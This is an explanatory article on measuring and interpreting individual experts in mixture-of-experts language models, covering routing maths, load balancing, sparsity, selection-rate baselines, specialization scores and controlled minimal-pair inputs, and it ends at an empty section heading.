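# Profiling individual experts in mixture-of-experts models

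## How experts and routers work, and what an expert profile records

A large language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token enters the model as a vector, a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers revises that vector until the model can use it to predict the next token. In a typical layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. In a dense model, every token goes through the same feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts model has several feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to only a few of them.

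Engineers build models this way to save computation. Mixtral 8x7B, whose weights anyone can download, has eight experts per layer and runs two of them on each token. Deng (2026) reports in *From Mixtral to Kimi K3* that the model has about 47 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and uses about 13 billion of them for each token.

Routing is a discrete choice that software can log, which is useful for studying how models work. The log lists which experts ran on each token of a text. If one expert runs on legal citations and hardly on anything else, that seems to be a clue to its function. An expert profile records how an expert's behaviour varies across kinds of input, compared with a stated reference. Each profile belongs to one expert in one layer because, as Deng points out, expert 7 in one layer is unrelated to expert 7 in another. "Behaviour" can mean several different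 things, which are easier to separate by following a single token through the layer.

### One token through one layer

The running vector for a token, to which every layer adds its output, is the residual stream. A mixture-of-experts layer reads a normalised copy of it, the hidden state $x$. The router is usually a single matrix $W_r$ with one row per expert, and multiplying it by $x$ gives every expert a raw score, the router logit:

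$$h = W_r\,x$$

The layer keeps the $k$ experts with the highest logits (top-k routing) and ignores the rest. Call the selected set $\mathcal{T}$. A softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1, converts the surviving logits into gate weights:

$$g_i = \frac{e^{h_i}}{\sum_{j \in \mathcal{T}} e^{h_j}} \quad \text{for } i \in \mathcal{T}, \qquad g_i = 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

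Each selected expert then computes its output $E_i(x)$. In most current models the expert is a small network of the form

$$E_i(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{Swish}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and $\text{Swish}(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$, with $\sigma$ the S-shaped sigmoid function, passes large positive numbers and squashes negative ones. The entries of the vector inside the large brackets are the expert's neurons. (The matrix $W_{\text{gate}}$ sits inside the expert and has nothing to do with the gate weight.) Finally the layer adds up the weighted outputs and puts the sum back into the residual stream $r$:

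$$y = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} g_i\,E_i(x), \qquad r_{\text{new}} = r + y$$

Suppose a layer has four experts, A to D, and routes each token to two of them. For one token, the router logits are 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, so the token goes to A and B, with gate weights of $e^{2}/(e^{2}+e^{1}) \approx 0.73$ and $0.27$. Suppose also that A's output vector has a length (norm) of 0.2 and B's has a length of 3.

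| Expert | Router logit | Selected | Gate weight | Output norm | Gate weight × norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | yes | 0.73 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| B | 1.0 | yes | 0.27 | 3 | 0.81 |
| C | 0.5 | no | 0 | not computed | 0 |
| D | −1.0 | no | 0 | not computed | 0 |

A profile can record selection, gate weight or size of contribution, and on this token the three measures compare experts A and B differently. The two are equal by selection. A's gate weight is almost three times B's, but B's contribution to the residual stream is more than five times as large as A's.

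Selection is the easiest to log, but it doesn't show how close an expert came to being selected. C missed the cut by half a point and D by two, yet the log records both as "not selected". Gate weights keep more detail, but they are relative. A's weight of 0.73 depends only on the gap between its logit and B's. If B's logit also reached 2.0 on another token, A's weight would drop to 0.5 even though A's logit was the same. A researcher who sees an expert's gate weight rise on medical text therefore has to check whether that expert's logit went up or the other experts' logits went down.

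In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) use the size of an expert's contribution, $g_i \lVert E_i(x) \rVert_2$, to find the texts on which it is most active. They argue that selection only gives an expert the opportunity to act, since a selected expert may still output a vector close to zero, and that vector is its only way of affecting the prediction. This seems right to me, but length is still a crude proxy for effect. Two experts' outputs can partly cancel, and a long vector may point in a direction that later layers barely use.

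Models also differ in whether the top-k cut comes before or after the softmax. In the equations above the cut comes first, as it does in the layer introduced in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017). *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) describes the layer with the softmax over all experts first. In the invented example, that order gives A and B weights of 0.61 and 0.22. The remaining 0.17 belongs to C and D, which never run, so the gate weights no longer add up to 1, and their total varies from token to token.

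### Where the design came from, and why people expected readable experts

In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991), Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues trained a handful of very simple networks together with a gating network to tell four vowels apart, using two acoustic measurements from each of 75 speakers. The vowels form two overlapping pairs, and different experts came to concentrate on one pair or the other, although the pairs were not specified in training. The mixtures were no more accurate than ordinary networks of similar size (all got 90% on the test speakers), but they needed only about half as many passes through the data. A follow-up by Nowlan and Hinton, *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, reported that such a system can uncover "interesting decompositions" of a task. In 2017, Shazeer and colleagues brought mixtures of experts into large language models,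 with layers of up to 131,072 experts. They also published what amounts to an early set of expert profiles. For a few of the 2,048 experts in an English–French translation model, they sorted the tokens in a training batch by gate weight and printed the top of each list. One expert's list was full of "researchers" and "innovation", and another's of "rapid", "quick" and "swiftly". A third expert responded to the word "a" in phrases like "plays a critical" and "plays a leading".

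The lists cover only a few of the 2,048 experts, and only the tokens with the highest gate weights. They don't show what else those experts processed, though people understandably took them as a sign that experts would be interpretable.

The vowel result also carries over imperfectly to modern models, because their experts are trained differently. Jacobs and colleagues got their clean division of labour by changing the error function. If $d$ is the correct output, $o_i$ the output of expert $i$ and $p_i$ its share, earlier systems minimised the error of the blend, $\lVert d - \sum_i p_i o_i \rVert^2$. Each expert then learns to correct the error the others leave, which couples the experts and tends to spread every case over many of them. The 1991 paper instead used error functions that require each expert to produce the whole answer, the simplest being $\sum_i p_i \lVert d - o_i \rVert^2$.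 A modern layer blends its experts' outputs again, and the model trains on the sum $y$, so B can learn to supply what A leaves out. The top-k cut restores some separation, because an expert that doesn't run on a token learns nothing from it, but the experts that run together remain coupled. Researchers still dispute what experts in language models specialise in, if anything.

### Load balancing

Without a countermeasure, routers tend to use very few experts. In every 1991 simulation, with four or eight experts, all but two or three ended up with a share of effectively zero. Shazeer and colleagues describe a feedback loop in their own models, in which the experts selected most often get more training and improve, so the router selects them even more. When they trained a model with 256 experts, four active per token, and no countermeasure, the busiest expert carried 17.8 times the average load.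 The average expert processes 4/256 of the tokens, so the busiest one processed roughly 28% of them.

Their remedy was to add penalties to the training objective. One of these acts on an expert's "importance", the sum of its gate weights over a batch $X$ of training examples:

$$L_{\text{importance}} = w \cdot CV\Big(\sum_{x \in X} g(x)\Big)^2$$

Here $CV$ is the coefficient of variation across experts (the standard deviation divided by the mean) and $w$ sets the strength of the penalty. A second penalty has the same form but acts on "load", a smoothed count of the examples each expert receives. They needed both because gate weight differs from selection, so one expert can receive a few examples with large weights while another receives many with small ones. With both penalties, the busiest expert's load fell to 1.14 times the average, and perplexity, a measure of prediction error, improved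 from 39.8 to 35.6.

Many recent models do most of the balancing with a bias instead. The developers give each expert a correction $b_i$ that enters the selection and nothing else. During training the bias goes up by a small step when the expert is underused and down when it is overused. *GC-MoE K3* (2026) describes how this works in Kimi K3, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. K3 also scores each expert with a sigmoid, $s_i = \sigma(h_i)$, in place of the softmax:

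$$\mathcal{T} = \text{the } k \text{ experts with the largest } s_i + b_i, \qquad g_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_{j \in \mathcal{T}} s_j}$$

K3 may apply a further overall scaling to the routed weights. With these formulas, the invented logits give scores of 0.88, 0.73, 0.62 and 0.27. Without biases, the router selects A and B, with gate weights of 0.55 and 0.45, which are much closer together than they were with the softmax. If C has a bias of 0.2, its total rises to 0.82, above B's 0.73, so C runs instead of B, with a gate weight of 0.41, even though the token and logits are the same.

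A selection count therefore reflects both how well the token matches the expert and how much the expert needed traffic during training. The biases are normally fixed once training ends, so comparing the same expert's counts on two kinds of text is still fair. Comparing two experts' counts on one text is riskier, and a careful study would also log the scores before the bias is added.

The bias method hasn't replaced penalties entirely. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, which popularised the method, found it still needed a weakened balancing loss alongside it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's report on its newer models, lists a bias step of 0.001 and a small extra loss, with weight 0.0001, to prevent extreme imbalance within a single sequence of text. Such a penalty works directly against the kind of expert people hope to find, one that takes nearly every token of a legal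 contract. Lasy and colleagues argue similarly that balancing over small batches spreads tokens on one subject across experts, because a batch with few subjects still has to fill all of them. It is hard to say how strong this pressure is at a weight of 0.0001.

Even when load is balanced on average, one expert can receive too many tokens in a particular batch. Some systems therefore cap the number of tokens an expert accepts, commonly at twice the balanced load. *Slicing and Dicing* notes that the overflow may go to the next-best available expert or skip the experts altogether. In such a system, a record of the router's scores can differ from a record of which experts ran.

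### Shared experts and routing sparsity

Some models add shared experts, which run on every token whatever the router decides. The layer output becomes

$$y = \sum_{s} E^{\text{shared}}_s(x) + \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} g_i\,E_i(x)$$

Shared experts are meant to handle what all tokens need, so that the routed experts can differ from one another. A shared expert has no selection profile because every token uses it. It still contributes to the layer's output, and a routed expert that looks dominant among the other routed experts may contribute little by comparison.

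Routing sparsity is the number of active experts divided by the number of experts in the layer, so a smaller ratio is sparser. The ratio is 2/8, or 0.25, for Mixtral, and Herbst and colleagues give about 0.06 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The survey *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) lists Kimi K2 with 8 active experts out of 384, or 0.02. For K2's successor, K3, Moonshot AI's announcement *Kimi K3* (2026) gives 16 out of 896, or 0.018, not counting its two shared experts. Some writers quote the inverse; for example, arxiviq's *Kimi K3* gives the model's sparsity as 56.

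The ratio is also the rate at which an expert would be selected by chance. If routing ignored the input and the load were even, a Mixtral expert would run on a quarter of the tokens of any kind and a K3 expert on fewer than one in fifty. An expert that runs on 20% of the tokens in Python code would therefore be unremarkable in Mixtral but far above chance in K3. Profiling a sparser model also takes more text, since an average K3 expert runs on only about 180 of every 10,000 tokens.

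The share of active parameters, which developers often advertise, differs from the share of routed experts that run. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model activates 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters, about 3%. K3 activates 104 billion of 2.8 trillion, close to 4%, but runs fewer than 2% of its routed experts. Its parameter share is higher because attention and the shared experts count as active for every token.

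### Variants that change what a record means

In the first few layers of *DeepSeek-V4*, a fixed hash function assigns experts according to the identity of the input token, with no learned routing. A profile of those layers would show each expert consistently handling its own list of tokens, but the hash sets those lists arbitrarily. The later layers have a learned router that computes scores with the square root of softplus, $\sqrt{\ln(1+e^{h_i})}$, instead of the sigmoid. These scores have no upper limit, whereas a sigmoid flattens out near 1, so the same gap between two high logits produces a larger gap between the scores.

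*Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) calls token choice, where each token goes to its own top experts, the dominant setting. The alternative is expert choice, where each expert takes the tokens that score highest for it. Under expert choice, whether an expert processes a given token depends on how the other tokens in the batch score, so a minimal pair (two inputs that differ in one chosen respect) isolates the effect of that difference only if the rest of the batch stays the same.

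The size of an expert's contribution is harder to measure in Kimi K3. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* shows that the model's routed experts work in a compressed space of 3,584 dimensions, half the model's full width of 7,168. The layer combines their outputs before projecting them back to full width. According to arxiviq's summary, the model also normalises the combined vector. The length of an expert's raw output therefore doesn't measure how much it adds to the residual stream, which also depends on which other experts ran for the same token.

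Newer models are also changing the residual stream. *DeepSeek-V4* widens it into several parallel copies and mixes them at every layer. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains that each layer in K3 draws selectively on earlier layers, whereas older designs sum them all equally. Methods that split a prediction into one additive piece per expert assume the plain sum, so they would need adapting before anyone could trust them on either model.

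### Superposition, sparse autoencoders and the logit lens

Working out what an expert adds, as opposed to when it runs or how much it adds, requires interpreting vectors. The main obstacle is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. This is possible because a space with $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ exactly perpendicular directions but far more that are nearly perpendicular. Concepts stored this way interfere with each other a little, and the interference stays low if few of them occur together. As a result, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. A neuron that responds to one concept is monosemantic.

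A second reason people expect experts to be readable is that they should have less superposition. A dense feed-forward network has to process every token, while an expert receives only some of them, so fewer concepts should have to share its neurons. Superposition can also occur across whole experts. Text contains far more topics and constructions than a layer has experts, so unrelated ones may well share an expert, making the expert itself polysemantic.

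A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for undoing superposition. Researchers train it, separately from the model, to rewrite a vector $x$ as a much longer vector $z$ that is almost all zeros, and then to rebuild $x$ from $z$:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Training minimises the reconstruction error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$. In the version that Lasy and colleagues use, TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest entries and sets the others to zero. Each entry of $z$ is a feature, which ideally stands for a single concept, such as dates or disease names. The training objective doesn't require features to match human concepts, so researchers have to check whether a given feature is interpretable. SAEs also take a lot of compute, since researchers normally train one for each layer they want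 to study.

The logit lens needs no training. A language model ends with an unembedding matrix $W_U$, which turns the final vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies that matrix early, to the output $v$ of a single component such as an expert:

$$\ell = v\,W_U$$

If the largest entries of $\ell$ belong to "Monday", "Tuesday" and "Friday", the expert is pushing the prediction towards days of the week. A related method, direct logit attribution, also approximates the model's final normalisation step, so that different components' effects on one target word can be compared. Both methods work best in late layers. Herbst and colleagues treat logit-lens readings from early layers as noisy because the vectors there are still far from the output vocabulary. Both methods also capture only an expert's direct effect on the output, so an expert that mainly prepares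 something for a later layer can look meaningless through the lens even if it matters a great deal.

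## Which experts ordinary text reaches, and what the counts are compared with

The simplest expert profile comes from running a model over a large collection of text (a corpus) and counting. For each expert and each domain, meaning a kind of text such as Python code or biology abstracts, the researcher works out the fraction of tokens that reached the expert. Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Lens*, define this selection rate as

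$$\text{rate}(E_i, D) = \frac{N_{E_i,D}}{N_D}$$

where $N_D$ is the number of tokens from domain $D$, and $N_{E_i,D}$ is the number of those for which expert $E_i$ was among the top $k$. The measurement is cheap, since it takes one pass over the text and no extra training. Researchers have nevertheless drawn opposite conclusions from it, partly because they compared the rates with different things.

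Suppose a layer has 64 experts and runs 8 of them on each token. With uniform routing, each expert would run on 12.5% of the tokens of any kind. Suppose also that one expert runs on 20% of the tokens in code and 18% of all tokens in the corpus. Its rate on code is 1.6 times the uniform rate but only 1.1 times its own base rate, so most of its excess over the uniform rate reflects how often it runs on text in general.

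The base rate includes the code in the corpus, so it can understate the expert's preference for code. Suppose the expert runs on 20% of the code and 18% of the whole corpus. If code makes up a tenth of the corpus, the expert runs on 17.8% of everything else, and its preference for code is negligible. If code makes up four fifths, the expert runs on only 10% of everything else, so it is twice as likely to run on code as on other text.

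| Reference for the 20% rate on code | Reference rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform routing (8 of 64) | 12.5% | 1.6 |
| The expert's rate on all text | 18% | 1.1 |
| Its rate on all other text, if code is 10% of the corpus | 17.8% | 1.1 |
| Its rate on all other text, if code is 80% of the corpus | 10% | 2.0 |

A study that reports a ratio to the base rate should therefore also report what the corpus contains. Some studies count in the other direction and ask what share of an expert's tokens comes from code. With the base rate as the reference, the two counts give the same ratio:

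$$\frac{P(E \mid D)}{P(E)} = \frac{P(D \mid E)}{P(D)}$$

If code is 10% of the corpus, it makes up 11.1% of this expert's tokens, and the ratio 11.1/10 is again about 1.1. When the ratio is close to 1 for every domain, routing is "corpus-proportional", which means each expert's tokens have roughly the same mix of domains as the corpus.

### The early counts

*ST-MoE* (2022) describes a model with an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. During training, the developers removed short spans from the text, marked each gap with a placeholder called a sentinel token, and had the decoder supply the missing words. Some of the encoder's experts processed mainly punctuation, while others processed mainly verbs, proper names, numbers, visual descriptions, or conjunctions and articles. The decoder's experts showed no such specialization in meaning or syntax.

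Those are notable examples picked from among the encoder's experts, so they don't show how common such experts are. *ST-MoE* backs them up with a number, the entropy of the routing of sentinel tokens:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of sentinel tokens that went to expert $i$. Entropy is zero if one expert takes them all and highest if they spread evenly. In the decoder they spread fairly evenly. The suggested cause is the training task. The decoder only ever produces short missing spans, so the tokens it handles together cover a narrower range of meaning than those in the encoder, which leaves less to divide up. If that is right, the decoder result says little about current language models. Most of these consist of a decoder alone, but they learn by predicting every token of ordinary text.

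*A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022) cautions that when no specialisation is visible, there may be no useful pattern or one that is hard to see. That caution applies well to the next large count, which Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues made on Mixtral 8x7B in *Mixtral of Experts* (2024).

Jiang and colleagues expected that some experts might have specialised in subjects such as mathematics, biology or philosophy. They recorded the expert choices in three of the model's 32 layers (the first, the sixteenth and the last) on subsets of the Pile, a public corpus assembled from many sources, and were surprised to find no obvious pattern by topic. The distribution over experts was very similar for physics and mathematics papers written in LaTeX, for biology abstracts and for philosophy papers. Only DM Mathematics, a set of synthetic exercises, differed a little, which they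 attribute to its artificial, narrow language.

They did find regularities in form. In Python code, the indentation tokens always went to the same experts, particularly in the first and last layers. Words that the tokeniser splits into several pieces, such as "self" in code or "Question" in English, often had all their pieces go to one expert. Neighbouring tokens also shared experts more often than chance would predict. For the top-ranked expert alone, chance means one repeat in eight. For either of the two selected experts, the next token avoids a repeat only if its first expert is one of the six unused ones and its second is one of the remaining five out of seven, so the chance of a repeat is

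$$1 - \frac{6}{8} \cdot \frac{5}{7} \approx 46\%$$

The ranges below cover the eight subsets of the Pile that they tested.

| Repeated from one token to the next | First layer | Sixteenth layer | Last layer | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked expert | 13.6–14.9% | 23.6–28.4% | 19.7–26.3% | 12.5% |
| Either selected expert | 44.9–49.9% | 61.6–67.0% | 44.5–53.6% | 46% |

The effect is clearest in the middle of the model. In the last layer it is weaker, and for DM Mathematics the rate for either expert (44.5%) is slightly below chance.

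The chance figures assume an even load, as does the 12.5% in the invented example. If some experts are busier than others, repeats become more common even when neighbouring tokens are unrelated. With $n$ equally busy experts and the rest idle, the top-ranked expert repeats once in $n$ tokens on average. Uneven load alone could therefore produce a rate of 28% only if it were about as uneven as if three or four of the eight experts handled all the tokens. Unevenness may well explain part of the excess, but probably not all of it. Routing in Mixtral seems to depend on something that carries over between adjacent tokens but averages out over a whole subject.

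*OpenMoE* (2024) took the same approach with progressively finer categories. Counts by domain or programming language showed little specialization, even for rare languages such as Assembly and Blitzmax, which one might expect to be routed differently from Java and Python. Natural languages separated relatively clearly, as did some tasks, especially mathematics. The strongest pattern appeared in counts by token identity, meaning the vocabulary item itself. Each token examined went to only a few fixed experts wherever it occurred, which *OpenMoE* calls "context-independent specialization".

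*OLMoE* (2024) introduced OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI with 64 experts per layer, 8 of them active, and profiled it alongside Mixtral. It measures domain specialisation, which is the selection rate defined above, and vocabulary specialisation, which is the same fraction for a single vocabulary item instead of a domain. For example, an expert's vocabulary specialisation for "protein" is the share of all occurrences of "protein" that reach that expert. *OLMoE* also plots how tokens from each domain flow between pairs of experts in different layers, which gives a first look at expert paths. Herbst and colleagues cite *OLMoE* as evidence that experts specialise in broad domains, and cite the Mixtral and OpenMoE analyses for the opposing view that experts respond to tokens and syntax.

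### How design and metric can produce different answers

Some of this disagreement probably comes from differences between the models. An average Mixtral expert processes a quarter of all tokens, and an expert with that load can run at most four times as often on one domain as on text in general. In a model with 8 of 64 experts active, the limit is eight times. A Mixtral expert also processes too large a share of the tokens to run only on a subject like biology, unless biology makes up a large part of the corpus.

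Jiang and colleagues also chose domains that are hard to tell apart by their tokens. Biology abstracts and philosophy papers are both formal English prose, made up mostly of the same common words and punctuation marks. If the router mainly responds to those, the two domains will have similar counts even if specialized experts handle the few technical terms. This explanation works less well for the LaTeX papers, whose markup should have stood out.

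Papers also differ in where they draw the reference line for uniform routing. For Mixtral, *OLMoE* draws it at 25% when counting both selected experts and at 12.5% when counting only the top-ranked one. Jiang and colleagues count both but draw it at 12.5%, which is correct if each bar shows an expert's share of all selections rather than its share of tokens. For OLMoE-1B-7B, the corresponding lines in *OLMoE* are 12.5% and 1.56%. A bar at 20% is therefore below chance on a plot with a 25% line and almost thirteen times chance on one with a 1.56% line. Counting only the top-ranked expert may also change the result, because the experts ranked first for a token may be more selective than the others selected for it.

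All of these lines are uniform references. An expert that receives many tokens in every domain will be well above a uniform line in each one, so it looks like a specialist on a plot of a single domain. Lasy and colleagues instead used the corpus as the reference in their study of OLMoE-1B-7B and gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI with 32 experts and 4 active. They report that routing across subsets of the Pile stays close to corpus-proportional. This agrees with the Mixtral result, even though these models have more and smaller experts, so Mixtral's small number of experts can't fully explain its flat counts.

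Lasy and colleagues propose that an expert specialises in a collection of narrow, unrelated features. An expert might, for example, handle dates in contracts, chess notation and drug names. Legal, gaming and medical texts could then each reach it at about its base rate, so the domain counts would be flat even though the expert was highly selective about tokens. They argue that balancing over small batches encourages this arrangement. That argument looks weak for OLMoE-1B-7B, which they report was trained on batches of four million tokens, since batches that large should contain many subjects. It would be stronger if the balancing penalty applied to smaller slices of each batch.

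### Scoring an expert's whole mix of tokens

With dozens of experts and many categories, a table of selection rates is hard to read, and some of its large ratios will be due to chance. Herbst and colleagues reduce each expert's profile to one number, which measures how much the expert's mix of tokens differs from the average mix in its layer.

The researchers first sort the vocabulary into clusters without choosing any categories themselves. They apply k-means, a standard algorithm that groups nearby vectors, to the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector per vocabulary item. They repeat this with 10, 50, 100, 1,000 and 5,000 clusters. With 5,000 clusters, one contains "bee", "bees" and "Honey", and another contains "ghost", "vampire" and "witch".

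Let $P_i(c)$ be the share of expert $i$'s tokens that fall in cluster $c$, and let $Q(c)$ be the average of that share over all experts in the layer. The specialisation score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions. It compares each of them with their midpoint $M = \frac{1}{2}(P_i + Q)$:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c P_i(c)\log_2\frac{P_i(c)}{M(c)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_c Q(c)\log_2\frac{Q(c)}{M(c)}$$

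A score of 0 means that the expert's mix equals the layer average, and 1 means that the two have no cluster in common. The values in between are not intuitive. Take just two clusters, code and everything else, with code at 10% in the layer average:

| Code as a share of the expert's tokens | Score |
|---|---|
| 11% | 0.0002 |
| 35% | 0.07 |
| 50% | 0.15 |
| 100% | 0.76 |

An expert with five times the usual share of code scores only 0.15, so scores that look small can reflect a strong preference.

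Small samples inflate the score, because a few tokens never match the average exactly. Herbst and colleagues correct for this with a random-expert baseline. For an expert that processed $n_i$ tokens, they simulate one that draws $n_i$ tokens at random from $Q$, then subtract its expected score from the real expert's score. When most clusters have several tokens, the expected score is roughly $0.18\,(C-1)/n_i$, where $C$ is the number of clusters. Their corpus for this analysis has a million tokens, so an average OLMoE expert processes 125,000 of them, and at 5,000 clusters the correction is about 0.007. For an expert that processes a fifth as many tokens, it is nearly 0.04, which is as large as some of the scores they report. At 10 clusters the correction is negligible for both experts.

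The layer average $Q$ gives every expert equal weight, so it differs from the mix of tokens in the corpus whenever some experts process more tokens than others.

Herbst and colleagues compute two versions of the score. The routing score uses the tokens that the router sends to the expert, and the functional score uses the tokens that the expert's output promotes, according to the logit lens. Across the layers of OLMoE-1B-7B, the routing score has two peaks, one early in the network and a larger one in the middle layers. The functional score rises steeply in the late layers, where the score at 5,000 clusters becomes much higher than the score at 10. They give exact figures for three experts, which they describe using labels written by a language model.

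| Expert and apparent role | Score | 10 clusters | 50 | 100 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, expert 60: fragments of Asian and African names | Routing | 0.112 | 0.122 | 0.165 | 0.186 | 0.176 |
| | Functional | 0.033 | 0.049 | 0.056 | 0.091 | 0.130 |
| Layer 14, expert 59: role-playing games | Routing | 0.028 | 0.054 | 0.060 | 0.097 | 0.102 |
| | Functional | 0.106 | 0.146 | 0.156 | 0.332 | 0.417 |
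| Layer 15, expert 17: closing brackets in LaTeX | Routing | 0.012 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.051 | 0.065 |
| | Functional | 0.049 | 0.111 | 0.136 | 0.294 | 0.349 |

Expert 60 in layer 9 has one of the highest routing scores in the model, but its output is varied. The other two have fairly ordinary input and very particular output. Herbst and colleagues conclude that late experts are "granular Task Experts" rather than specialists in broad domains, because a domain specialist should score high even with only 10 clusters.

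The scores don't fully support this conclusion. Splitting a cluster into smaller ones can raise the divergence but never lower it, whatever the expert does. The five clusterings aren't exact subdivisions of one another, so expert 60's routing score can dip slightly at the end, but scores still tend to rise. A rise from 10 to 5,000 clusters is therefore expected, and the random-expert baseline doesn't remove it because it corrects only for sample size. The routing and functional scores also rise in almost the same proportion, by factors of about 5 and 7 for the bracket expert and 3.6 and 3.9 for the role-playing expert. These two experts stand out because their functional scores are several times their routing scores at every setting.

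The clusters also group vocabulary items, whereas *OLMoE* uses "domain" to mean a kind of text. One cluster at the coarsest setting consists of word stems such as "analys", "synth" and "correl", which don't correspond to any school subject. An expert that processed every token of every legal contract would receive mostly "the", "of" and commas, much like any other expert, so its routing score would be low. The role-playing expert is close to this case. It mostly receives connecting words like "and" and "into", but in passages about game mechanics, which its routing score of 0.03 to 0.10 doesn't reflect. An expert can therefore specialise strongly by domain and still have a low routing score with these clusters.

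Comparing layers at a fixed number of clusters avoids the first problem, so the rise in the functional score in later layers is better evidence. Some of that rise may come from the logit lens, which is more accurate for later layers than for early ones.

### Experts that are busy in every subject

A 2026 study used the name "standing committee" for a small group of experts that receives most of the routing weight in every subject. If that holds widely, it seems to undercut the idea of specialist experts, because the same few would receive most of the weight for law, medicine and algebra.

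*MoE Lens* reports a similar concentration in DeepSeekMoE, which has two shared experts and 64 routed ones, six of which are active for each token. Chaudhari and colleagues ran seven datasets through it, including English books, French questions, source code and school mathematics problems. They call an expert specialised in a domain if its selection rate is well above the uniform rate of 6/64, or 9.4%. Only a few experts met that standard in any domain, and most showed little domain-specific activity. Very few experts together accounted for over half of all selections. The minimum possible is four, because an expert can take at most one of a token's six places. With uniform routing, it would take 33 of the 64 experts to account for over half.

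These rates are compared with the uniform rate of 9.4%, so the finding has two possible readings. The experts above 9.4% may be domain specialists, with different experts exceeding it in French and in mathematics, or they may be a standing committee, with the same experts exceeding it in every domain, in which case they are not specialised. Dividing each rate by the expert's own base rate would distinguish the two.

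A layer with a standing committee can still have specialists among its other experts, but the committee can make them harder to notice. In the earlier example of a layer with 8 of 64 experts active, suppose that five experts run on every token. The other 59 share the three remaining places, so each runs on about 5% of tokens on average. Suppose also that one of the 59 runs on 20% of the tokens in legal text. That rate looks unremarkable next to the uniform rate of 12.5%, and the expert ranks far below the five by number of selections, but the rate is four times the average for the 59. The five busy experts behave much like shared experts, although they emerged in training and nobody designed them, and the other 59 can still divide the remaining work by topic, syntax or anything else.

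The committee limits how much the specialists can contribute. If five experts hold 80% of the gate weight in every subject, the others supply a small part of the layer's output, unless their output vectors are much longer. If a study represents every subject with exam questions in the same format, that format may account for some of the overlap between subjects.

Chaudhari and colleagues also tested how much the lower-ranked experts add. For each token, they added the top-weighted expert's output to the residual stream and compared the result with the same sum for all six active experts. The cosine similarity between the two vectors (1 if they point the same way, 0 if perpendicular) was as high as 0.95 in some layers. When they ran the model with one routed expert per token instead of six, perplexity rose by only 5%.

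The cosine figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because both vectors contain the same residual stream. Suppose two expert outputs are perpendicular to each other and to the residual stream, and each is a little under a quarter of its length. Adding each output to the residual stream still gives two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.95. The perplexity result avoids this problem because it measures the model's predictions, and it suggests that five of the six experts add little on these texts. But the top-weighted expert changes from token to token, so the layer may still depend on dozens of experts even if one per token is nearly enough. Removing a particular expert for every token would test more directly whether the model needs it.

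### What selection counts leave open

A count treats a selected expert as a single unit, but different parts of it may be used for different texts. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) identifies the most important neurons for each domain and tests whether routing alone can explain why the sets differ. Routing affects all the neurons in an expert together, because it determines which tokens reach the expert and how heavily each one is weighted. If routing were the only difference between domains, an expert's neurons would have the same order of importance in every domain. The set for law might include 50 neurons from an expert and the set for medicine only 20, but those 20 would be among the 50.

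The selected sets don't nest in this way. The researchers repeated the selection with a score that ignores the size of the gate weights, choosing either 6.25% or 12.5% of the neurons. The overlap between selected sets was then 68–81% within a domain and 19–37% between domains, and the gap appeared in all 12 combinations of model and selection size. An expert can therefore run equally often on legal and medical text and still process them differently, so similar counts across domains are poor evidence that a model treats the domains alike.

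High counts are no better as evidence of importance, because a selected expert may still add almost nothing to the residual stream.

Counts also don't show why the router sent a token to a given expert. Suppose an expert runs on medical text at three times its base rate, and the corpus is large enough to rule out chance. The cause could be the subject, but it could also be medical text's longer sentences or its greater number of Latin suffixes, abbreviations, citations and numbers with units. The counts by natural language in *OpenMoE* have the same problem, because a French corpus and an English one usually cover different subjects. Parallel texts, which give the same content in both languages, remove that difference. To test the medical expert, a researcher would need some sentences that keep the numbers and syntax but change the subject, and others that keep the subject but drop the Latin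 suffixes.

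## Inputs built to differ in one respect

To test whether an expert responds to medical subject matter, a researcher can write pairs of sentences instead of searching a corpus for them. "The patient's sodium rose from 131 to 140 after treatment" and "The reservoir's salinity rose from 131 to 140 after rainfall" have the same numbers and syntax, but only the first is medical. If the expert runs on the medical sentence but not the other across many such pairs, neither the numbers nor the syntax can explain the difference.

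The researcher still has to choose the token at which to compare the routes. "Patient" and "reservoir" are different words, so a difference between their routes may only reflect the router's response to particular words, which *OpenMoE* found to be strong. "Rose" is the same word in both sentences, so a difference there has to come from the context. The changed word also has to come before the token being compared. In most language models, a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so every token before the first changed word takes the same route in both versions.

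### Overlap and chance

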